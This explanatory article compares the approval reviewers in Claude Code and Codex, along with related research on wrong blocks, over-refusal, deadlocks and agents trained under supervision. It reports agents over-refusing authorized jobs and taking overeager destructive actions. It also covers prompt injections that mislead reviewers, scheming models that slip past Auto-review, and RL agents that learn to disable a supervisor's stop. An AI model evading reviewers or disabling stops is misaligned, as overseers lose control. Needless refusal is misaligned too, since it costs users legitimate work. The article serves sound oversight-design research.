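At launch, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking at low reasoning effort. OpenAI found that stronger models were better at detecting risk and judging what the user intended. Trębacz and colleagues report that, in OpenAI's internal use, Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than in manual mode.

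The two reviewers receive quite different evidence:

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most actions except reads and edits inside the project | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's messages to the user | No | Yes |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Tool calls | Yes, except simple lookups | Yes, where relevant |
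| Tool outputs | No | Yes, where relevant |
| Extra facts | The repository's state before a command that could discard work | Read-only checks by the reviewer, used rarely |

With default settings, if either agent tried to delete the shared branches, its reviewer would see the command. In Codex, the command would go to the reviewer because the sandbox blocks network access. Auto-review could also see the list of branches that the agent had printed, which might include colleagues' names. But it would read the agent's assurance that the branches were old and any instructions that an attacker had hidden in the output.

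When a command deletes a folder inside the project, Claude Code's check reviews it, while Codex normally runs it without review because the command stays inside the sandbox.

Anthropic commissioned the evaluation company Trajectory Labs to test its own auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review against prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This doesn't show that Anthropic's reviewer is better, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models without a reviewer, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. Without a reviewer, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review cut successful attacks by about 70%. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review after the test.

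### When the command doesn't reveal its effect

A reviewer who sees everything the agent wrote can still not know what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove build files and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which runs instructions stored in a project file. Those instructions delete only the build folder in one project, but delete the source code and its history in another. A person looking at a permission prompt would see the same command in both cases.

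A system called Caper runs an agent's command in an isolated container and gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed. If the model approves the changes, Caper keeps them. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason. Its developers tested it on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command.

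Replacing auto mode's reviewer with Caper inside Claude Code reduced the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. Both setups used the same open-weight agent and the same OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the improvement must come from the way Caper reviews actions. The choice of models also means that the 62.7% figure doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it.

In a separate comparison, Caper's reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins when it had the full conversation but no report of the command's effects. It blocked about as many when it had a model's prediction of the effects, based on the command and the files named in the command. With a report of the observed effects, it blocked 1.0%.

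A trial run works best when all the effects stay on one machine. Caper can't undo a message to a remote server, so it turns off the network and reports attempted connections. For the branch deletion, the report would show an attempt to reach the server but not which branches would be deleted. A malicious program could also detect the trial and wait until the real run to do damage.

### Flagged sessions under each mode

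Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was, and again on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

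Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode did better at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

People could choose between the two modes, so the work in each may not have been similar on average, as it would be in a randomized trial. Some people choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. When Kunsman checks every command on production infrastructure, his session counts as manual, and it has far more opportunities for severe harm than a session that edits a web page. This could make manual approval look worse than it is. Longer sessions in auto mode could have the opposite effect, because they give the agent more time to do damage.

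The percentages also leave out every session that the safety systems didn't flag. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, 5 of which involved serious harm, and the systems flagged all 5 along with some harmless ones. If they flagged 80 manual sessions and 200 auto mode sessions, the shares of flagged sessions with serious harm would be about 6.3% and 2.5%, even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the flagging rates. So the comparison is some evidence that auto mode isn't much worse than the manual approval it replaced, but it can't establish how much safer auto mode is.

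### What the companies leave to people

Anthropic and OpenAI both warn against relying on these reviewers alone. At launch, Anthropic cautioned that auto mode might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or the check had too little information about the environment. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testing found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands that the user hadn't approved. They don't expect this type of system to provide firm guarantees, and they don't offer it as protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. A scheming model could write a request that looks harmless or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

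Designers can have a model approve routine actions and send sensitive ones to a person. Zhou started building such a tool at Nuro before auto mode existed, using a small model to approve the routine 90% of actions. But an agent that takes 500 actions would still prompt a person 50 times. By that point in a session, Anthropic's testers were catching only about 5% of dangerous commands.

A narrower option is to name a few actions that always need a person's approval. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* gives a rule that stops the agent before any command beginning with `git push`, and the check can't approve the command in the user's place. Git can delete remote branches with such a command, so the rule would have let the user decide on the branch deletion. The user can also type "don't push until I review" into the conversation, and the check will block pushes. But the check has to find that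 message again each time, and it may stop blocking pushes if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message.

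## What wrong blocks cost

A safety check that flags a harmless action usually does the most damage under a bare veto, because the user loses the work. Critics of vetoes therefore usually start with over-refusal, which means blocking or declining legitimate work because it looks dangerous.

### How often two deployed checks are wrong

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's own employees, the fast first stage of Claude Code's auto mode had a false positive rate of 8.5%, or about 850 wrongly flagged calls. Both stages together had a rate of 0.4%, or about 40 calls.

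In exchange, the second stage raised the miss rate on 52 real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. It can only release actions the first stage has flagged, so it could not have lowered the miss rate.

A rate of 17% in 52 cases means about 9 misses, which leaves a lot of uncertainty. A standard 95% range for a measured share $\hat p$ in $n$ cases, the Wilson interval, is:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

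With $\hat p = 9/52$, the range is about 9% to 30%. For 40 wrong blocks in 10,000 calls, it is only 0.3% to 0.5%. Anthropic therefore knows much more precisely how often its check wrongly blocks its own staff than how often the check lets dangerous actions through.

Other workplaces could see very different rates of wrong blocks. When Ji and colleagues tested the check on deliberately ambiguous requests, it wrongly blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it evaluated, about 80 times Anthropic's figure. Ordinary work contains fewer borderline cases, but a user who often gives vague instructions should expect more wrong blocks than Anthropic's staff had.

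Trębacz and colleagues published similar figures for Codex's Auto-review.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% | 0.9% (it approved 99.1%) |
| Sample of harmless actions | Tool calls by Anthropic staff | Requests to leave the sandbox that OpenAI's users had approved |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% | 9.7% (it caught 90.3%) |
| Sample of overeager actions | 52 real cases | Synthetic cases |

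The figures don't support ranking Auto-review above auto mode, either on strictness or on how much it catches. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. That is 1% of the reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions, so Auto-review's block rate is higher than auto mode's when measured against reviewed actions and much lower when measured against all actions.

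The two companies also defined "harmless" differently. OpenAI counted an action as harmless if the user approved it, but people approve nearly every prompt, so some of the 0.9% may have been correct denials. Synthetic dangers, meanwhile, could be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

### How small rates add up over a long run

A rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but an agent may make hundreds of calls. If a check wrongly blocks each harmless call with probability $f$, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in $n$ checked calls is:

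$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

For $f = 0.004$ and $n = 200$, this is $1 - 0.996^{200}$, or about 55%.

If a wrong block ends the run, fewer than half of these harmless runs finish at the first attempt. Suppose the agent then starts again from the beginning, as often as necessary. The average number of calls it needs to finish is:

$$\frac{(1-f)^{-n} - 1}{f} \approx 307$$

The check has added more than 100 calls to a 200-call job. If a wrong block instead requires only one retry, the same error rate adds about one call.

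Anthropic built auto mode the second way for this reason, and reports that the agent usually finds another path. Even with this design, the first stage alone would be a nuisance, since it would wrongly block 8.5% of calls, or about 17 in 200.

A retry doesn't always work, though. Trębacz and colleagues report that in their snapshot, Codex found an acceptable alternative after 4 of Auto-review's 7 denials and stopped to ask the user about the other 3. If a job runs overnight, stopping to ask could waste the whole night.

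The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. A check that misreads a project's deployment command will probably misread it every time. Errors that cluster like this affect fewer runs, but they recur within each affected run, and restarting doesn't help.

As a rough comparison from ordinary use, Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a denial, correct or not. If each checked call had an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, wrong blocks alone would produce that share in sessions of only 26 checked calls. Gusto's sessions may be short, its error rate may be lower, or its wrong blocks may cluster in the same sessions.

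### False alarms from what the agent has read

Suppose an agent opens a web page that contains a prompt injection, ignores the injection and carries on with the user's task. Its next call is harmless. But a guard model that reads the history will also read the attack, and may flag the call anyway.

Mou and colleagues found this fault in several guard models. One of their test sets has 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, 868 safe and 352 unsafe. As a guard, GPT-4o caught every unsafe step but judged only 55.7% of all steps correctly, or about 680. Since 352 of those were unsafe, only 328 were safe, so it must have flagged the other 540 safe steps, or 62%. The same arithmetic gives the false positive rates of the other guards.

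| Guard model | Unsafe steps caught | Safe steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 62% |
| ShieldAgent | 97% | 54% |
| TS-Guard | 89% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 4% |

GPT-4o has the highest catch rate, but an agent under its veto could hardly get anything done after reading a poisoned page. Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard to judge separately whether a proposed call is connected to the attack, which probably explains much of its advantage.

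Guards also raise false alarms when the danger comes from the user's own request instead of injected text. On steps from AgentHarm, which tests such requests, GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 78% of the safe steps and TS-Guard about 46%. Guards seem to react to anything alarming in the context, whatever the call itself would do. These false alarms matter less than those triggered by injected text, because stopping a harmless step in a harmful job hurts nobody.

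Auto mode's check never reads tool outputs, so injected text in a web page can't trigger it in this way. Auto-review reads some outputs, so injected text in those could trigger it.

### Agents that refuse without a check

Over-refusal is harder to measure in an agent than in a chatbot, which either answers a harmless question or declines. With an agent, it may not be clear until halfway through a job whether it has permission for the next step, and it can also fail because it lacks the skill.

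Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, dealt with this by building four versions of each job with the same tools and workflow. One is ordinary and harmless, one looks risky but is authorized, one looks routine but requires a forbidden action, and one is openly harmful. They ran 17 configurations of models and agent software on 1,000 such families, or 4,000 tasks. Five of the models show the range:

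| Agent's model | Risky-looking authorized jobs completed | Routine-looking forbidden jobs handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The uncensored version of Qwen completed more than twice as many authorized jobs as the ordinary one, so the ordinary model probably failed more from caution than from lack of skill. Not all of this caution is necessary for safety, since Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 on the forbidden jobs and completed twice as many authorized ones.

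None of the agents in the table had a separate check, so removing a veto wouldn't recover the lost jobs. Adding a check can lose more jobs, and it adds little safety when the agent is already strict. Yang and colleagues tested GuardAgent, a system that writes a small program to screen tool calls. With GPT-5.5, it reduced completion of authorized jobs from 28.7% to 18.2% and raised safety on the forbidden jobs only from 99.5% to 99.9%. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it raised safety from 91.2% to 98.9% with almost no loss of completed jobs.

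Their own remedy uses a small model to rewrite the agent's reasoning just before it acts, instead of blocking the action. The rewrite steers the agent away from a forbidden step or a needless refusal. This doubled GPT-5.5's completion of authorized jobs to 57.8% and left its safety on the forbidden jobs at 99.5%, although safety across all four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. The researchers trained the small model on jobs they had built in much the same way as the test, so it may do less well elsewhere.

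Cruder ways to make an agent careful also suppress legitimate work. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) amplified the internal signal that accompanies refusals in three language models. At the strongest setting that still produced coherent text, this removed 82% to 90% of harmless tool calls. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested agents that operate phones. Given a four-step instruction to question every permission request, the agents nearly stopped granting permissions the task didn't need, but they also granted substantially fewer of the permissions it did need. A one-sentence reminder reduced needed permissions less in some models.

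### Screening conversations, and falling back to a weaker model

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They protect chatbots rather than agents, but they are one of the best publicly documented cases of a developer reducing wrong blocks.

The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that Anthropic judged not statistically significant in the original tests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) still reports that the refusal rate and the amount of computing it needed made the system less practical to deploy.

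The later version cut refusals to 0.05%. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong refusal over 200 exchanges would fall from about 53% to about 10%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* attributes part of the gain to a two-stage design. The first stage uses little compute to screen every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, so a false alarm in the first stage uses some extra compute without the user noticing. An earlier build of the two-stage system sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

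The new system was also harder to jailbreak, partly because its classifiers read each answer together with the question. The improvement therefore didn't come from a looser threshold. Some over-refusal is an engineering fault that developers can fix by giving the safety check better evidence.

Anthropic chose a milder response than refusal for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. This substitutes a different model rather than a different action. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious and found that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

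That average doesn't show how unevenly the safeguard affected users. At launch, most biology and chemistry requests fell back to Opus, so a programmer might never notice the safeguard, while a biologist lost the stronger model for nearly everything. As of autumn 2026, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research.

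The classifiers also read files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch to the weaker model. The conversation then stays on that model until the user changes it back, and the same text may trigger the switch again. Users are also billed for some wrong blocks, because Anthropic charges for certain requests that it blocks before producing any answer, including those its biology classifier stops. It does this to deter coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

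At first, Anthropic didn't tell users when its safeguard for AI research requests had limited the help they got. Fortune (2026) reported that AI researchers complained and that Anthropic decided to make the fallback visible. A hidden downgrade is arguably worse than a refusal, because the user can't tell a false alarm from a poor answer and has no reason to appeal.

### Users who switch the check off

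Annoyed users can remove a check. Just before auto mode became the default, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with nearly all prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either run it that way or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. About a fifth of those who answered the questions on permissions said they approve requests by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who sometimes bypasses permissions from the start, complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something."

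*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, or 28%, the user had turned on automatic approval. That is close to the share of Claude Code sessions that start without approval prompts, so the figure alone doesn't show that automatic approval makes damage more likely. The two samples also cover different users.

The effect on safety can still be large. Suppose a share $b$ of users switches the check off, and the check misses a share $m$ of harmful actions for everyone else. If the users who switch it off have no other protection, the overall miss rate is:

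$$b + (1-b)\,m$$

Auto mode's first stage alone misses 6.6% of overeager actions, and the full check misses 17%. If everyone keeps the full check on, the first stage alone loses its whole advantage once $b$, the share of users who turn it off, reaches $(0.17 - 0.066)/(1 - 0.066)$, or about 11%. It wrongly blocks about 17 in every 200 calls, which could easily lead 11% of users to turn it off.

This estimate may make vetoes look worse than they are. The evidence on users switching off checks comes from permission prompts, which interrupt the user every time. A wrong block that the agent works around by itself may annoy users much less.

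### When many wrong blocks are worth it

Supporters of a veto reply that wrong blocks should be weighed against the harm that the check prevents. Under the cost-based threshold, a check is justified in blocking an action that is almost certainly harmless if the possible harm is severe enough.

Suppose one request in a million would help somebody build a biological weapon, and a classifier wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. That is about 50,000 wrong blocks for each dangerous request. If each wastes ten minutes, together they waste about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of one person's work. It is well worth losing that much time to prevent an epidemic, but it would be absurd to lose it to protect a branch that takes a day to rebuild.

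Anthropic defended Fable 5's safeguards on similar grounds, accepting overly broad classifiers so that it could release the model safely and soon. The alternative was to keep withholding models of this class from the public, and even a biologist whose requests are constantly sent to Opus is no worse off than if Anthropic had done so.

The reply is weaker when a wrong block itself does serious harm. A flagged request may come from someone designing a drug or repairing a hospital's network, and the harm can then go well beyond ten wasted minutes. To address this, Anthropic lifts some of the safeguards for organizations it has vetted. At launch, these were a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with selected biology researchers to follow.

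## When the agent and the check get stuck

A wrong block does little harm if the agent finds another way to finish the job. If it can't, the result may be a deadlock, in which the check rejects everything the agent proposes and the agent can't finish. Correct blocks can also cause deadlocks, because some tasks can't be finished safely.

An agent can also get stuck in less obvious ways. A robot may stop safely before reaching its goal, or keep switching between two permitted options. An agent and its check may keep exchanging proposals and objections.

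### When no action is safe enough

The water tank's shield never runs out of safe actions as long as the tank behaves as the model allows, because it keeps the agent in states with at least one safe action. A shield that tolerates some risk, like those Pranger and Könighofer build, doesn't guarantee this.

Suppose the risk threshold is 5%. An action leads to a state with no risk 90% of the time, and otherwise to a state where even the safest action carries a 40% risk. Its total risk is $0.1 \times 0.4$, or 4%, so the shield permits it. But 10% of the time, the agent ends up in the second state, where every action exceeds the 5% threshold and the shield permits none of them.

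The shield therefore needs a default for such states. Pranger and Könighofer's shields allow only the least risky action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) also allows any action whose probability of staying safe is within a margin $\kappa$ of the safest action's. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the agent in this example could take any action with a risk of up to 45%. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar fallback, although its theory assumes that a safe enough action always exists.

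Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, avoid the empty set by making the threshold relative. If $r(s,a)$ is the lowest risk the agent can achieve after taking action $a$, the shield permits $a$ when:

$$\delta \cdot r(s,a) \le \min_{a'} r(s,a')$$

The safest action always passes, so the shield can't create a deadlock. But with $\delta = 0.5$, it permits anything up to twice as risky as the safest action, which means a 2% risk when the safest action has a 1% risk, and an 80% risk when the safest has a 40% risk. If one action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the agent can still reach states in which every action is likely to break the rule.

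A shield that learns from accidents can also end up blocking every action available to the agent. Shperberg and colleagues propose a table of past catastrophes, which could eventually list every action in some state, so they add a default policy for that case. They don't specify the policy, but it might be braking for a car or doing nothing for a coding agent.

Caution can also prevent a shield from improving. Brorholt and colleagues estimate risks from the agent's own experience. Suppose the data so far show that an action's risk lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A shield that assumes the risk is 30% blocks the action, so the agent never collects the data that might show the true risk is 12%. In the extreme case, the shield prevents all exploration and never becomes less strict. A shield that assumes the risk is 10% would permit the action and learn faster, but might allow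 more accidents.

### Stopped short of the goal

A minimal-change filter can leave a robot motionless even though a safe route exists. Suppose the robot's target is at (0, 0) and a round pillar with a radius of 1.5 is centered at (0, 3). The robot starts at (0, 6), and its controller always steers straight at the target.

When the robot reaches the pillar at (0, 4.5), the controller still commands a velocity pointing straight into it. The filter replaces this with the closest velocity that doesn't take the robot into the pillar. Standing still is closer to the command than moving sideways, so the filter outputs zero. The robot stays there indefinitely without breaking any safety rule.

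Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, work out where such rest points occur. Let $h(x)$ be zero on the obstacle's edge and positive outside it, and let $v(x)$ be the velocity that the controller requests. If the robot can move equally freely in every direction, the filter holds it at a point $x^*$ away from its target exactly when:

$$h(x^*) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad v(x^*) = -c\,\nabla h(x^*) \;\text{ for some } c > 0$$

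The gradient $\nabla h$ points directly away from the obstacle, so the robot gets stuck only where it touches the obstacle's edge and the controller pushes it straight inward.

This robot can usually get past the pillar. If it arrives slightly off the center line, the requested velocity has a small sideways part, which the filter lets through, and the robot slides around. But if the controller corrects sideways errors six times as strongly as it closes the remaining distance, then near the top of the pillar it pulls the robot back to the center line, and the robot gets stuck at the rest point.

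Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) simulated this layout in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*. Their controller handled the goal and the safety rule in one optimization instead of using a separate filter. Even a robot that started well to one side, at (4, 4), stopped at the same place on the pillar and failed to reach the target.

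A designer can't always eliminate the problem by tuning the system. Mestres and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a robot on a flat surface with a single bounded obstacle has an odd number of rest points, and therefore at least one. Intuitively, the paths that pass to the left of the obstacle must separate somewhere from those that pass to the right, and a robot at that point goes neither way. The best outcome is a single unstable rest point, because a slight nudge then frees the robot.

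*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) reports achieving that outcome by training the controller together with its filter. Before training, robots starting anywhere in one region got stuck, but afterwards every simulated path reached the target. Such training won't work everywhere, since Mestres and colleagues also describe an indented obstacle that traps some robots no matter which stabilizing controller the designer chooses. In three dimensions, a filter can keep a system circling on the obstacle's surface forever.

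Reis and colleagues solve the problem by rotating the controller's preferred directions as the robot nears a point where it would stick. They prove that this leaves no rest points on the obstacle's edge. This is compatible with the odd-number result, which covers controllers that respond only to the robot's current position, because the rotation gives the controller a kind of memory. Other remedies weaken the safety guarantee. According to *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024), one earlier method for breaking deadlocks changes the safety constraint and can let the system leave the safe set.

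Substitution could cause a similar standstill in software. If a check replaces the command to delete old branches with one that lists them, the list still shows the old branches, and the agent may issue the delete command again.

### Wavering between two options

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a small wheeled robot with a component that predicted the consequences of its actions. Twice a second, this component simulated about 30 possible moves, looking 10 seconds ahead, and steered the robot toward those that were safest for everyone. A second robot, standing in for a human, headed straight for a virtual hole 60 centimeters across that it couldn't sense. The first robot could save the second by driving into its path, which made the second robot swerve away. With only one robot to save, the first robot succeeded every time.

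The researchers then added a second robot in danger, at the same distance from the hole. In a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) reports 33 runs. The rescuer saved one robot in 16 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14, although it had time to save at least one. Videos showed what Winfield calls "dithering", in which the rescuer started toward one robot, detected the danger to the other, turned, and lost the time it needed.

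The robots' starting positions and times always varied slightly by chance. As a result, the predictions sometimes showed one robot in danger slightly earlier, and the rescuer committed to helping it in time.

The component started each round of predictions afresh, so it ignored how far the robot had already travelled. The researchers could have programmed a rule for choosing between the two victims but decided not to, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. But a rule against wavering doesn't have to rank the victims. The robot could keep to its current choice unless the alternative became better by a set margin.

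### Proposals that never pass

The data from TRIAD suggest that agents that revise their plans rarely get stuck in an endless loop with a check, though in principle they could. TRIAD's guard model returned 1,885 revision requests over 12,075 rounds of checking. Sun and colleagues counted how many further rounds each request took to settle.

| Attacker's text | Revision requests | Settled after one further round | Settled after two | Reached the limit |
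|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 1,318 | 95.3% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| In a tool's output | 567 | 88.9% | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| All | 1,885 | 93.4% | 4.1% | 2.5% |

About 47 requests reached the limit of three attempts. Returns seem to diminish with each further round. The first settled 93.4% of all requests, while the next settled about 62% of those still open. If a fourth attempt also settled about 62% of the remaining requests, it would settle another 1.5% of the original total, so a low limit on attempts seems sensible.

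"Settled" means that the guard model either approved a new proposal or refused the task, so some of these loops ended without the user getting anything. The tests also involved planted attacks, where the agent can usually fix its plan by ignoring the attacker. A dispute about what the user meant, as with the shared branches, may be harder to settle.

### How designers end a standoff

Each common exit has a different weakness:

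| Exit | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Backup action | The check carries out an action that engineers chose in advance | It has to be safe wherever the agent might get stuck |
| Least risky action | The check permits the safest option available | That option may still be dangerous |
| Revision budget | The run ends after a set number of rejected proposals | The user may get nothing |
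| Count of denials | The run stops, or a person takes over | An agent can stay just under the limit |
| Termination | The software ends the run because no person is present | The work may be half done |

Claude Code's auto mode stops the agent and turns to the user after 3 consecutive denials or 20 in total. If Claude Code is running without an interface where a person could answer, it terminates the process instead. Codex's Auto-review interrupts the agent's turn after 3 consecutive denials or 10 in the last 50 reviews. Any review that doesn't end in a denial resets the consecutive count. Auto-review also reports timeouts separately from denials, so the agent doesn't treat a slow reviewer as evidence that an action is unsafe.

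The limit on the total matters most in long sessions. A harmless agent would collect 20 denials after about 5,000 checked calls at the 0.4% rate of wrong blocks that Anthropic measured on its own staff's work. It would collect them after about 63 calls at the 31.9% rate that Ji and colleagues found on deliberately ambiguous requests. Auto-review's rolling window avoids slow accumulation because old denials drop out of the count.

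The window also allows a persistent agent to continue for longer. If the agent mixes in enough harmless requests, it can receive 9 denials in every 50 reviews for as long as the turn lasts, whereas auto mode would stop it at the 20th denial. Even stopping there may be too late, because the chance of a harmful action getting through in 20 proposals is about 98%, by the same calculation that gave 43% for three. These limits therefore protect better against an agent stuck in a loop than against one looking for a harmful action that the check will miss.

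Counting denials doesn't help with wavering, because every move Winfield's robot made was permitted. A limit on time or steps would eventually stop such an agent, but it would work better if the software also measured progress and detected when the agent had returned to an earlier state.

### When stopping does the damage

Most of these exits depend on the agent being safe once it stops, which is often not the case on the road. In November 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi became stranded on trolley tracks in San Diego with the crossing gates down. According to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, it reversed through a gate arm to clear the tracks, and no train hit it. A check with an absolute rule against driving through a lowered barrier would have kept the car on the tracks.

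The same month, several Waymo taxis couldn't get through flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Stopping may well have been right for each car, but a blocked street can delay an ambulance.

A designer can account for this by treating "stop" as one more action with a risk of its own. In a state $s$ where nothing meets the normal safety limit, the check would choose:

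$$a^* = \arg\min_{a \,\in\, A \cup \{\text{stop}\}} \text{risk}(s,a)$$

On an ordinary street, stopping would often win. On the tracks, breaking the barrier would.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause harm in software. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that attempted migrations (changes to how a database stores its data) on a live database. Suppose an agent splits a column of customer names into two, deletes the old column, and then tries to update the website that reads it. If the check allows the deletion but blocks the update, the website breaks. Every further denial prolongs the outage, and if a limit terminates the process, the site stays broken until somebody notices.

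The check could prevent this by judging the whole sequence before the first step. Some databases can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, but a transaction wouldn't cover a website running on another server. For changes that no transaction covers, the designer can have the check approve a way back in advance, such as restoring the old column from a copy, and refuse any step that would block it. As with the control invariant safe set, the agent may then enter only states from which it has an approved way back.

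## What agents learn from being checked

Many agents train with a safety check in place, and the check can affect what they learn. An agent may learn to avoid the actions the check blocks, which is what the designer wants. But it may also carry on as though the check didn't exist, come to depend on it, or learn to disable it. The outcome depends partly on the training algorithm and partly on what the software records when the check intervenes.

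### When the agent's choice isn't what happens

Langlois and Everitt study this question by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. The ordinary model has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a rule $P_S$ for how actions change the state, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that gives later rewards less weight. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds $P_A$, the rule that turns the agent's policy into the action carried out:

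$$\widetilde{\mathcal{M}} = (S, A, P_S, P_A, R, \gamma)$$

Suppose an agent would delete some branches with probability 60%, list them with probability 30% and ask the user with probability 10%. If a check rules out deletion and rescales the other probabilities, the agent lists the branches 75% of the time and asks 25% of the time. $P_A$ can also depend on the whole policy, so the model covers a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network before letting it act.

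An agent can get more reward under such a check in two ways. It can steer toward situations where the check has less effect, for example by disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive. It can also change its policy so that the check interferes less with the current action, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. The agent might do this by looking harmless to an overseer, but it might also do it by no longer proposing forbidden actions, so some behavior they label "adversarial" is what a designer wants.

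### Why one agent disables the stop and another leaves it alone

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for completing a path, but half the time a supervisor stops it along the way and it gets nothing. Before setting out, the agent can disable the stop, which reduces its reward by 1.

Some algorithms maximize reward directly. Evolution strategies, for example, try many variations of a policy and favor the ones that earn the most:

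$$\pi^{\text{RM}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R_t \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

Here, policies that leave the stop alone get an average reward of 5, and policies that disable it get $10 - 1 = 9$, so the algorithm learns to disable it. If the path gives a reward of $R$ and the supervisor stops the agent with probability $q$, disabling the stop raises the average reward whenever the penalty for disabling it is less than $qR$. A check that intervenes more often therefore gives the agent a stronger incentive to remove it, even if every intervention is correct.

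Langlois and Everitt prove that direct reward maximization finds the best policy for the environment with the check included, so it has both incentives.

Q-learning works differently. It keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of what each action is worth in each state, and in the long run its estimates satisfy:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

$P_A$ doesn't appear in this equation. When the supervisor stops the agent, Q-learning records a reward of 0 for stopping, and its estimate for continuing stays at 10. It values the path by the best available action, which is to continue, so the path is still worth 10. Because that is more than 9, the agent doesn't interfere with the stop.

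The agent has no loyalty to its supervisor. It simply overestimates a path that really pays 5 on average.

This result depends on recording the action that actually happened. If the software recorded "continue" whenever the agent tried to continue, even if the supervisor stopped it, the estimate for continuing would fall to 5. Q-learning would then compare 9 with 5 and disable the stop, just as the reward maximizer does. The agent also has to keep trying every action in every state. If the supervisor stopped it every time, it would never learn that the path gives a reward of 10.

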